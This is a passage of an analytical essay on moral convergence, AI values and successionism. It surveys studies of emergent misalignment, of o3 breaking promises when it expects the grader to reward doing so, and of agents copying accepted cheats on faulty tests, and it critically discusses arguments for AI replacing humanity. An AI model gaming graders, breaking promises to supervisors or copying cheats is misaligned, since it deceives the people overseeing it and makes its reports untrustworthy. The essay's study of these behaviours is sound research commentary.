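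Several findings fit the shared-data explanation better. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that a model may judge an act permissible in one language and impermissible in another. The available writing varies by language in a way that moral truths do not, although weaker language skills could explain some of the difference. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers with surveys of moral attitudes and found that they may match well for Western countries but be far off for communities underrepresented in the training data. Larger and fine-tuned models often matched the surveys better, but one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave answers opposite to the survey results.

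The models' explanations are also suspiciously similar from case to case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted explanations by stage of moral development and found that each model had almost the same profile across six quite different dilemmas. Model size and design made little difference. People vary their reasoning more, so the models may have learned a style of moral explanation that does not depend much on the case.

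A better experiment would start with models that had not learned the same morality. Researchers could train two groups of models from scratch on texts that match in language, science and mathematics but differ in ethics. One group's texts might put loyalty to family above fairness to strangers, and the other's might do the reverse. The texts should also differ on some matters of taste, such as whether mountains are more beautiful than the sea. The researchers would measure how far apart the groups were, then let each model reflect by arguing both sides of a question, looking for inconsistencies in its views and training on its own conclusions, with no outside grader rewarding particular answers. They would then ask the original questions again.

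Suppose models from different groups disagree on 60 questions out of 100 before reflection, and models within a group disagree on 15. The different texts then account for about 45 disagreements. If models from different groups disagree on 20 questions after reflection, and models within a group still disagree on 15, reflection has reduced the gap from 45 questions to 5, or by about nine-tenths.

| Result after reflection | What it would suggest |
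|---|---|
| The groups stay as far apart on ethics as before | The training texts determine the values, and reflection doesn't correct them |
| The groups come together on ethics but not on taste | Shared reasoning can lead to moral agreement |
| The groups come together on both | The models' design or the method of reflection pulls all opinions together |
| Models within each group drift apart | Reflection mostly magnifies chance differences |

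The experiment would be hard to do well. Novels, laws and histories are full of moral judgement, so preparing texts that differ only in ethics would take great care. Fine-tuning existing models would be cheaper, but those models have already learned from novels, laws and histories like these. Even a clear success would apply only to neural networks trained on human language, not to every possible mind.

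In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in 54 separate runs. Three values appeared in the instructions of every model, while some others were typical of only one. However, the models had overlapping training data, and writing down a value did not guarantee that a model would act on it.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a two-billion-parameter model score its own answers during reinforcement learning, with no instructions about what to reward. All 60 runs used the same model, but the results differed widely. Some versions claimed human feelings, one sounded like a Communist Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a small model scoring itself is a poor proxy for careful reflection. But the results show why an experiment would need many models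 in each group, since with only one run per group, researchers could mistake chance for a moral difference.

Conversation alone may not show whether a model's values would survive reflection either. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play characters with different values and talk to one another. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o changed their values, as did 6.4% of those played by a less stable model. A model that stays in character provides little evidence of whether the character's values would survive reflection, so a test would need models that learned their values in training.

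### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, the models began to give harmful advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which showed that it depended more on the code's apparent purpose than on the code itself.

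In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to 21–24%.

One explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, and that fine-tuning it on bad examples makes it act like a villain in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by looking for a pattern in a model's internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes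 Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

The villain explanation may be incomplete. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause, and measured rates of misalignment vary considerably with who judges the answers and where they set the threshold. The faults also depend on the kind of bad training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice make harmful recommendations.

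People who think value is fragile can take emergent misalignment as confirmation that a small fault in training can spoil a model's behaviour in situations far removed from that training. But the result fits poorly with the comparison to an AI that lacks a single value, because the models' good traits seemed to get worse together. This suggests that developers might be able to improve those traits together too.

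In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations in which a model is rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data alone and the other on data that included 5% of these conversations. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 of the tests and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

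In another version of the experiment, the special conversations were all about health. The resulting model still cheated less on programming tasks and showed less deception in its reasoning. Training on good traits also made models harder to corrupt later with bad medical examples. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main results on one open model but got much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

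In the earlier example, a 70% chance of getting each of ten independent values right gave only a 2.8% chance of getting them all right. If the values instead all come out right or wrong together, that chance is 70%. Real models are somewhere in between, and may be closer to independence. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI models that did well on one alignment test tended to do well on others, but the average correlation was only about 0.11.

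They also found that scores for good traits rose from OpenAI's o3 model to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. The rise could reflect greater intelligence, as an optimist about moral convergence would expect, or greater effort by OpenAI to instill those traits. Training that aims only at capability is a better test of convergent benevolence.

### Models that try to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran something close to such a test. They studied copies of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers wanted or what it predicted the grader would reward. The two usually look the same because a grader normally rewards what the developers want.

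To test whether the model was following the grader or OpenAI's leaders, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of it at each stage and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

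| Stage of the run | Promise broken when the model believes the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was very honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded and very dishonest when it thought otherwise. It often stated this choice openly in its written reasoning. Across 14 programming tests, models from later in the run also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters such as coding style.

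If intelligence brought good values by itself, more training for capability should have made o3 more inclined to keep its promise, whatever the grader wanted. Someone who believes in convergent benevolence could reply that the rewards corrupted o3, but that would mean accepting that an AI's values depend on how developers train it. They could also reply that o3 was not intelligent enough. This is harder to rule out, but it implies that behaviour may get worse before it gets better.

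The effect may not be universal. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) attempted the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so reward-seeking could depend on details that developers can change.

Researchers are trying to work out which details of training matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

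A calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task and a general habit of guessing what the grader will reward can each be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each special trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, but the general habit can still be rewarded 10,000 times. A general habit of honesty would have the same advantage as long as every grader rewarded honesty, but where a grader makes mistakes, guessing what it will reward scores better.

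Reward-seeking also makes good test results harder to trust. A model that seeks high marks will do well on an alignment test if it detects that it is being tested, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of this. The encouraging results of Jagadeesh and colleagues could therefore partly reflect models becoming better at recognising what evaluators like. Their finding that the trained models resisted later corruption is some evidence against this, though they acknowledge that the source of that resistance needs more study.

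### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can change without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code just to pass the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time.

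In other experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Whether the file contained any accepted cheats mattered more than how many it contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
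|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The first column is higher than 7% for gpt-5.6-luna because the instructions also said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone was enough to start the cheating. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, cheated least when it had no example to copy, so newer models were not consistently better behaved.

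Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still copied the idea. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. Once the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

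Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

The agents came to behave alike without reasoning their way to any moral truth. Much as people do, they copied others and did what the system appeared to permit. AI systems can also converge in this way, on bad behaviour as easily as on good. Tests of one model at a time can therefore miss how that model will behave in a group.

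Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, was an exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, which would support the belief that careful training works. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat.

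### What the results do to each belief

The results count most against convergent benevolence. The o3 experiment came closest to testing it, and in that experiment the model's honesty came to depend more on its estimate of the grader's preferences. A single training run can't refute a claim about much more intelligent systems, but none of these experiments supports the near-certainty that would justify launching at once.

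Optimists have a stronger case if they claim only that good values are fairly easy to instil. Models trained on human writing share many human moral judgements, larger ones tend to disfavour coercive power, and a little training on good traits can improve behaviour in unrelated areas. In the simple model of delay, these findings affect the decision to wait only if they change how much another year of work would raise the chance of success. If better methods doubled that gain from two percentage points to four, the credence in convergence needed to justify launching at once would rise from 0.95 to 0.975. If those methods already made success nearly certain, a delay would add little. Evidence that alignment methods work can therefore favour either waiting or launching at once, depending on how much work remains.

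People who think training will miss the narrow range of values needed for a good future can point to emergent misalignment and reward-seeking, where values that looked right in one setting failed in another. But these experiments measured broken promises, bad advice and cheating, and could not show that a future with slightly wrong values would be worthless. They also don't show that such errors can't be fixed, since developers found several of them in models they could still study and retrain.

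The similarity between human and AI judgements is somewhat encouraging for successionists, but a model that keeps its promises only when a grader rewards it for doing so would be a poor successor to humanity.

Agreement between today's models should do little to change the view of someone who is unsure whether minds converge morally. The experiment with different moral texts could change it much more. Researchers would have to train new models from scratch, but these would not have to be more capable than existing ones, so the experiment could still be run during a pause on stronger systems.

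## Successionism and the case for speed

In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. The post does not mention what would happen to humans, though many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace them. He had used the comparison for years as a warning and had backed Amodei's plan to slow AI down. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that he still worries about AI safety.

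Successionists go further than the post did. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2026) describes them as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They offer four main arguments: AI minds could have better lives than humans, succession is an unavoidable step in evolution, preferring humans is a prejudice, and the growth of intelligence or energy use is good in itself. None of these requires all intelligent minds to converge on one morality, and only some give a reason to hurry.

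### Better lives than human ones

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues from the welfare of future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for our own economic gain. But a different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so the people who suffer from the warming would not have existed without the policy that caused it. If the policy is still wrong, that can't be because it makes particular people worse off than they would have been. Shiller concludes that we should care how well off future generations are, whoever they turn out to be, and should greatly improve their wellbeing when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

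He then assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. Artificial creatures could then fall in love, write novels and stay healthy forever. They might also need far less land and energy than humans do. Shiller thinks that once people can design creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them.

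He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not want to bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether humanity has a duty to replace itself or doing so would merely be "the good and decent thing".

Some people think struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures any imperfections that would improve their lives, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery. He doubts that improving humans would work as well, because human bodies are hard to repair and need a lot of food and space. He tells people who value diversity that artificial creatures could vary more than humans do, and that a small number of humans could remain.

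His principle applies only when existing people would lose comparatively little. Many people would consider going without children, or knowing that humanity was ending, a very large loss. The assumption about vices is also doubtful, because developers do not choose a model's traits one by one. OpenAI's o3, for example, learned to break promises when it predicted that a grader would reward it for doing so.

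A person can welcome artificial descendants without wanting humans to disappear. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after people now alive have died.

### Succession as the next step of evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would supplant biological humans, and he thought of these machines as humanity's children. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, sets out a similar prediction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

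1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI systems or technologically augmented humans will inevitably take over. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is the weakest, since the smartest people do not usually run countries. But the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and a human might be more like the gap between humans and other animals, which gave humans a great deal of power.

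He also thinks people should welcome the change. In *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Speaking to Patel, he describes it as a stage in a cosmic history in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things now design other intelligent things. He says people can choose to regard these designed minds as their offspring or to be horrified by them. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

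Patel accepts all four steps but does not find them reassuring. He points out that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He adds that someone in Russia who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution to expect. Sutton grants that some kinds of succession would be bad, and he wants any change to be voluntary. When Patel suggests giving AI systems prosocial values, Sutton asks whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. His optimism therefore does not come from a belief in moral convergence.

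Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to hurry. Everyone will die eventually, but few people conclude that they should die sooner. Inevitability makes a delay less worrying for successionists, because a pause could not prevent the outcome they want. People could use the time to influence which AI systems succeed them and on what terms.

Sutton has other reasons to dislike a coordinated pause. In a speech reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that people and AI would do better through "decentralized cooperation" than by pursuing a common purpose. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. This might be a reason to give such systems more freedom once they exist, but not to create them sooner, since delaying their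 creation does not enslave anyone.

In *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026), the writer Ginevra Davis argues that building a superintelligence to succeed humanity could be the meaning of human life. She suggests that humans might have a purpose in the same sense that a finch's beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. But she accepts the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that people who learned that aliens had bred them for food would know their purpose without finding a meaning they could embrace. A satisfying meaning would also have to matter on a cosmic scale, connect with people's own lives, and be good.

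Davis thinks superintelligence easily meets the first two conditions. It could shape the whole universe, and it would learn from almost everything people have written. She calls the third condition the most tenuous. She sees no reason to expect worse moral judgement from digital minds than from biological ones, because there is nothing magical about carbon. That argument gives no reason to expect good judgement either, and she admits that an indifferent superintelligence might destroy human civilisation as casually as builders destroy an ant colony. If people rushed to create a successor that turned out to be bad, they would be in much the same position as the humans in Nozick's example.

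### Prejudice and the value of an unaligned future

Musk says the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The word implies that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. If an AI can suffer, it seems arbitrary to ignore its suffering because it is made of silicon. But caring equally about AI systems does not make it acceptable to replace humans with them. Someone who cares equally about two groups of people would not let one replace the other just because its members were happier.

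Matthew Barnett, who is willing to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, has a more detailed argument. He does not want humans to go extinct, which he says would be terrible for the people alive at the time. He is an antirealist who cares especially about his family, his friends and other living people. He takes a more impartial, utilitarian view of people who do not exist yet, and he thinks this view supports delaying AI less than many utilitarians suppose.

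The usual case for delay rests on Bostrom's argument that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long wait. Barnett objects that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to an AI takeover. A large enough asteroid would destroy civilisation and everything it might have become, whereas an AI that killed or disempowered humanity could still build a civilisation across the galaxy, full of beings whose lives had value. To show that this would be a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, a utilitarian has to argue that the AI's future would be worth much less than a human one. In the simple model of delay, Barnett questions whether B is much lower than G.

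He considers two ways to show this. The first is that AI systems might not be conscious, but many people who worry about AI risk think that consciousness depends on the computations a mind performs, in which case AI systems could well be conscious. The second is that AI systems might care less than humans do about promoting wellbeing. Barnett has found few careful arguments for this, and thinks someone could just as easily assert the opposite. Given the lack of better evidence, he suspects that people who want to delay AI are relying on a preference for the human species. He compares an AI takeover to the ordinary passing of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and people with somewhat different values take their place. He finds it plausible that an AI's future would be as good as a human one, but does not claim to have shown it.

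One critic of Barnett's argument says that human generations share genes and a culture, so the next generation's values will be much closer to ours than an arbitrary AI's would be. Barnett answers that real AI systems won't be arbitrary, because developers will shape them with human data and training methods. He also suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in arguments for delay, to see whether the arguments still sound impartial.

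Developers' influence makes AI values less mysterious, but experiments on reward-seeking show that it does not guarantee good ones. Few possible goals have anything to do with wellbeing, so not knowing an AI's values does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. Barnett needs some reason to think that training or economic pressure will produce good values more often than chance would. He says that economic pressure will push AI systems to become more like people, but humanlike agents can still be indifferent to others.

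Barnett's premises would seem to favour a pause for study even if good and bad outcomes were equally likely. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an AI's future is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. The AI's future is also worth 100 on average, so a utilitarian who had to choose now would be indifferent. But a utilitarian who could first find out its value would choose it if it was worth 150 and keep the human future otherwise, which raises the average to 125. Barnett says that people should suspend judgement until stronger evidence emerges, and a pause might be a good time to look for it.

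He replies to supporters of a pause that waiting would greatly harm people alive today, who might die before AI could extend their lives. He tells one critic that this may be their real disagreement. If so, his argument about AI values mainly removes a reason for delay, and his reason for speed is the interests of living people.

### Growth as the good itself

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants faster technological progress, including in AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, co-founded the movement and also founded the AI company Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base the movement's principles on physics.

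Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Living things do this by making copies of themselves, and intelligence helps them find new resources. They regard capitalism as another form of intelligence because it directs resources to the organisations that use them. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along, and they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

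A tendency in nature is not good just because it exists. A reader of the notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature tends to return the nutrients in a body to the soil. A defender of e/acc could reply that the movement values life and its expansion, so it would want the doctor to treat her. But that reply relies on life being valuable, which the laws of physics do not explain. Increasing entropy would be a poor goal to use instead, since entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a thin gas.

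Thermodynamics gives no reason for haste either. It describes the direction a process tends to take, but not its speed. A chemical reaction that releases energy too quickly can cause an explosion.

Jezos and bayeslord also have an argument for speed that does not depend on succession. They think markets adapt better than central planners, and they appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more. For example, suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each, the other half leaves three, and the offspring inherit their parents' fitness. The average is two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population belongs to the fitter type, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at two. By analogy, regulation that makes every company do the same thing leaves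 the market with no variation to select from.

This is a reasonable argument for letting companies try different methods when their failures are small. It works because the less successful members of a population disappear while the others carry on. But if one company's mistake killed everyone, no one would be left to adapt. Fitness is also different from goodness, since a parasite can thrive by harming its host.

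The notes briefly discuss whether humanity's successors could be "zombies", which are highly intelligent but have no conscious experience. Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry, because they think that consciousness emerges once intelligence reaches a certain scale and that zombies would lose out to conscious competitors. They give no evidence for this, and competition could just as well favor zombies, since consciousness might use energy without improving performance. Even if conscious systems won, they might be cruel.

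### Whether to hurry towards a successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Samuel describes a symposium that Faggella organised on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. When the former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella thinks it unrealistic to expect humans, or anything like them, to stay in charge forever. He calls what he values most "potentia", and considers human happiness and love minor compared with what more advanced minds might achieve.

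An AI might not be a worthy successor, so someone has to check whether it is. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a worthy successor's future is worth 150, and a successionist is 70% confident that current AI systems would be worthy. Ten years of study would show whether they are, but the delay would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. If the study showed that the systems' future would be worth less than a human one, humans would stay in charge.

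| What an unworthy successor's future is worth | Expected value of succession now | Expected value after ten years of study |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (worse than a human future) | 120 | 134 |
| 0 (nobody is conscious) | 105 | 134 |
| −100 (conscious beings suffer terribly) | 75 | 134 |
| 150 (any successor is as good as a worthy one) | 150 | 149 |

In the first two rows, this successionist would prefer succession now to a human future, but would still do better to wait. Rushing is the better choice only in the last row, where the successor's character makes no difference. Anyone who accepts the view in that row has to explain why a universe with nobody to enjoy it, or one full of cruelty, would be as good as a flourishing one.

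The calculation assumes that people can learn to distinguish worthy systems from unworthy ones by studying them. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether they had created an artificial mind. If they could not, waiting would reveal nothing about consciousness. A successionist who valued an unconscious future at 0 would then prefer succession now, valued at 105, to a human future valued at 100, but would have to accept a 30% chance that the universe ends up with nobody in it.

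Shiller's argument does not support haste either. He recommends replacement only once people can design creatures with significantly better lives, and he does not argue for reaching that point as soon as possible. Researchers could move slowly, make sure the creatures really were happy, and still carry out everything he proposes.

### What critics of successionism say

One objection to successionism is that nothing has value unless it has value to someone. This counts against treating energy use as good in itself. It also counts against Sutton's attempt to judge succession from the point of view of the universe, since the universe presumably has no point of view. The objection is weaker against Shiller, because his artificial creatures would be conscious and their lives would have value to them.

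Some critics argue that people may defend their own future without proving that it is the best possible one. Parents can make dinner for their child without showing that the child deserves food more than other children do. Similarly, people could refuse to give up their place in the world even if someone proved that an AI would use it better.

Without limits, this principle would also let AI developers pursue their own goals, and let an AI take over the universe because it wanted to. It therefore needs a rule against taking what belongs to others, which would protect existing humans from any successor they had not agreed to. The principle is less helpful for deciding what should happen in the distant future. Some people feel no closer to the humans who might live in ten thousand years than to the AI systems that might live then.

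Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as conscious, rational beings, and that people should prevent human extinction. They would consider an artificial successor that carried on this value, but only if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus had brought humanity close to extinction. On their view, nobody needs to hurry to build one unless such a threat is close.

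Other critics try to explain why successionism appeals to people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people can find relief in believing that their replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. In a podcast hosted by Sean Illing, Samuel traces the movement's vision to old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. These explanations don't refute any of the four arguments, since a comforting belief can still be true, but they give successionists a reason to check whether they would find the arguments convincing if the conclusion were less comforting.

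Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides a much larger group. Successionists expect humans to be replaced by AI systems that are a separate kind of being. According to Torres, many other people in Silicon Valley reject that idea but want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Some of them hope ordinary humans would live on alongside the posthumans. Torres thinks this is implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

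People who hope for coexistence do not want the extinction that Torres predicts, though Torres may be right that it would happen. They also do not all want rapid AI development. The people Torres discusses include Altman and Amodei, who favour slower progress than AI companies could achieve, and Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt.

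## Moral uncertainty and the case for careful development

Successionists and their critics disagree about who should shape the future. Morally uncertain people have a more basic problem, because they don't know what a good future would be. The natural advice is to keep options open, think for longer and then act on the answer. This works best if people who reflected for long enough would reach the same answer and want to act on it. Otherwise, more time might not resolve their disagreement.

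### Whether people would agree after reflection

In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask how likely WAM-convergence is, in which most people with power come to see what is good and want to pursue it. These people must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Anna gives money to a hospital because she thinks this is the best thing she can do. If she would keep giving after learning that something else was better, she cares about the hospital more than about doing what is best. WAM-convergence requires people who would switch, because only they would follow a moral argument to a conclusion they did not expect.

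People already agree on many moral questions, but some of that agreement comes from pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such agreement might not last if people no longer needed to trade with their neighbours or fear them.

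The abolition of slavery and the spread of civil rights look like better grounds for hope, but people judge the past by modern values, so they will naturally see history as moving towards those values. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, might judge the same history less favourably. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people enjoying life. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now raise and slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Forethought accepts that all of this is disputable, even for utilitarians.

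Even if moral progress is real, its causes might not help resolve the moral questions that remain. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. Developers could also design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain about it.

The World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of people since 1981, offers some evidence that values are diverging worldwide. Between 1981 and 2022, the average answers of 76 countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 value questions that appeared in every round. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality for children to learn fell from 39% in the first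 round held there to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The main gap is between rich Western countries and everyone else, though neighbouring countries have become more alike.

Some of this divergence may be temporary. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but acceptance rose in both places, so Hong Kong might be changing more slowly. Australia and Pakistan, however, moved in opposite directions on obedience. The survey also records what people think now, mostly without much reflection, so it cannot show what they would think after more reflection. The results are still evidence against the idea that wealth and contact with other cultures are enough to bring everyone to the same values.

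### Better advice and greater wealth

Advanced AI might make moral reflection far more effective. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that even the most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. AI systems could also settle many factual disputes that look like moral ones. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a good enough forecast would resolve their disagreement.

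People would still have to want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. Most people also have commitments they would not subject to philosophical scrutiny. Someone would probably still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after thousands of years of moral reflection, they would no longer see why their partner should come before a stranger.

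Wealth might make people more generous. Selfish wishes often cost little to satisfy, while the wish to help others has almost no upper limit, so people with even a slight wish to do good should end up spending most of their money on it if they become rich enough. Current giving by billionaires offers little support for this prediction. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought adds that some selfish wishes have no limit either, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival or to live through another thousand years of bliss.

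Patient people may gain influence over time, since they save more and their savings grow. If altruists are more patient than others, they could eventually control most resources. But people who serve a foolish ideology can be patient too. The process is also slow, so savings will have had little time to grow if people make the most important decisions soon after advanced AI arrives.

### Two ways for agreement to fail

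Forethought's main argument against expecting WAM-convergence is meant to hold whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, people have something to converge on, but it may be far from what they want. If externalism is also true, they could all learn the moral truth and not be motivated to act on it. Even if internalism is true instead, people who knew that a moral belief would change their motives might avoid acquiring it. Some people already dislike hearing how much they ought to give to charity, perhaps for this reason.

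If antirealism is true, what is good may depend on what each person would want after reflecting in the way they think best. People would then start from different intuitions and use different methods. When an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one person might give up the intuition and another might reject the theory. Neither is necessarily making a mistake that an AI adviser could point out.

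Agreement on a theory would not be enough either. Two people who become classical utilitarians and want to fill the universe with happiness must still decide which experiences are best, including some that no human has had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. A small disagreement about which experience is best could lead them to want quite different universes.

The realist half of this argument is more speculative. Nobody knows how strange the moral truth would seem, and people can't avoid an unwelcome truth unless they suspect what it is. Many people also change their behaviour after hearing moral arguments, even demanding ones. The antirealist half is more convincing, but it depends on how closely people would need to agree. Two people who want slightly different universes have little to worry about if each would find the other's nearly as good as their own.

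### How narrow the target is

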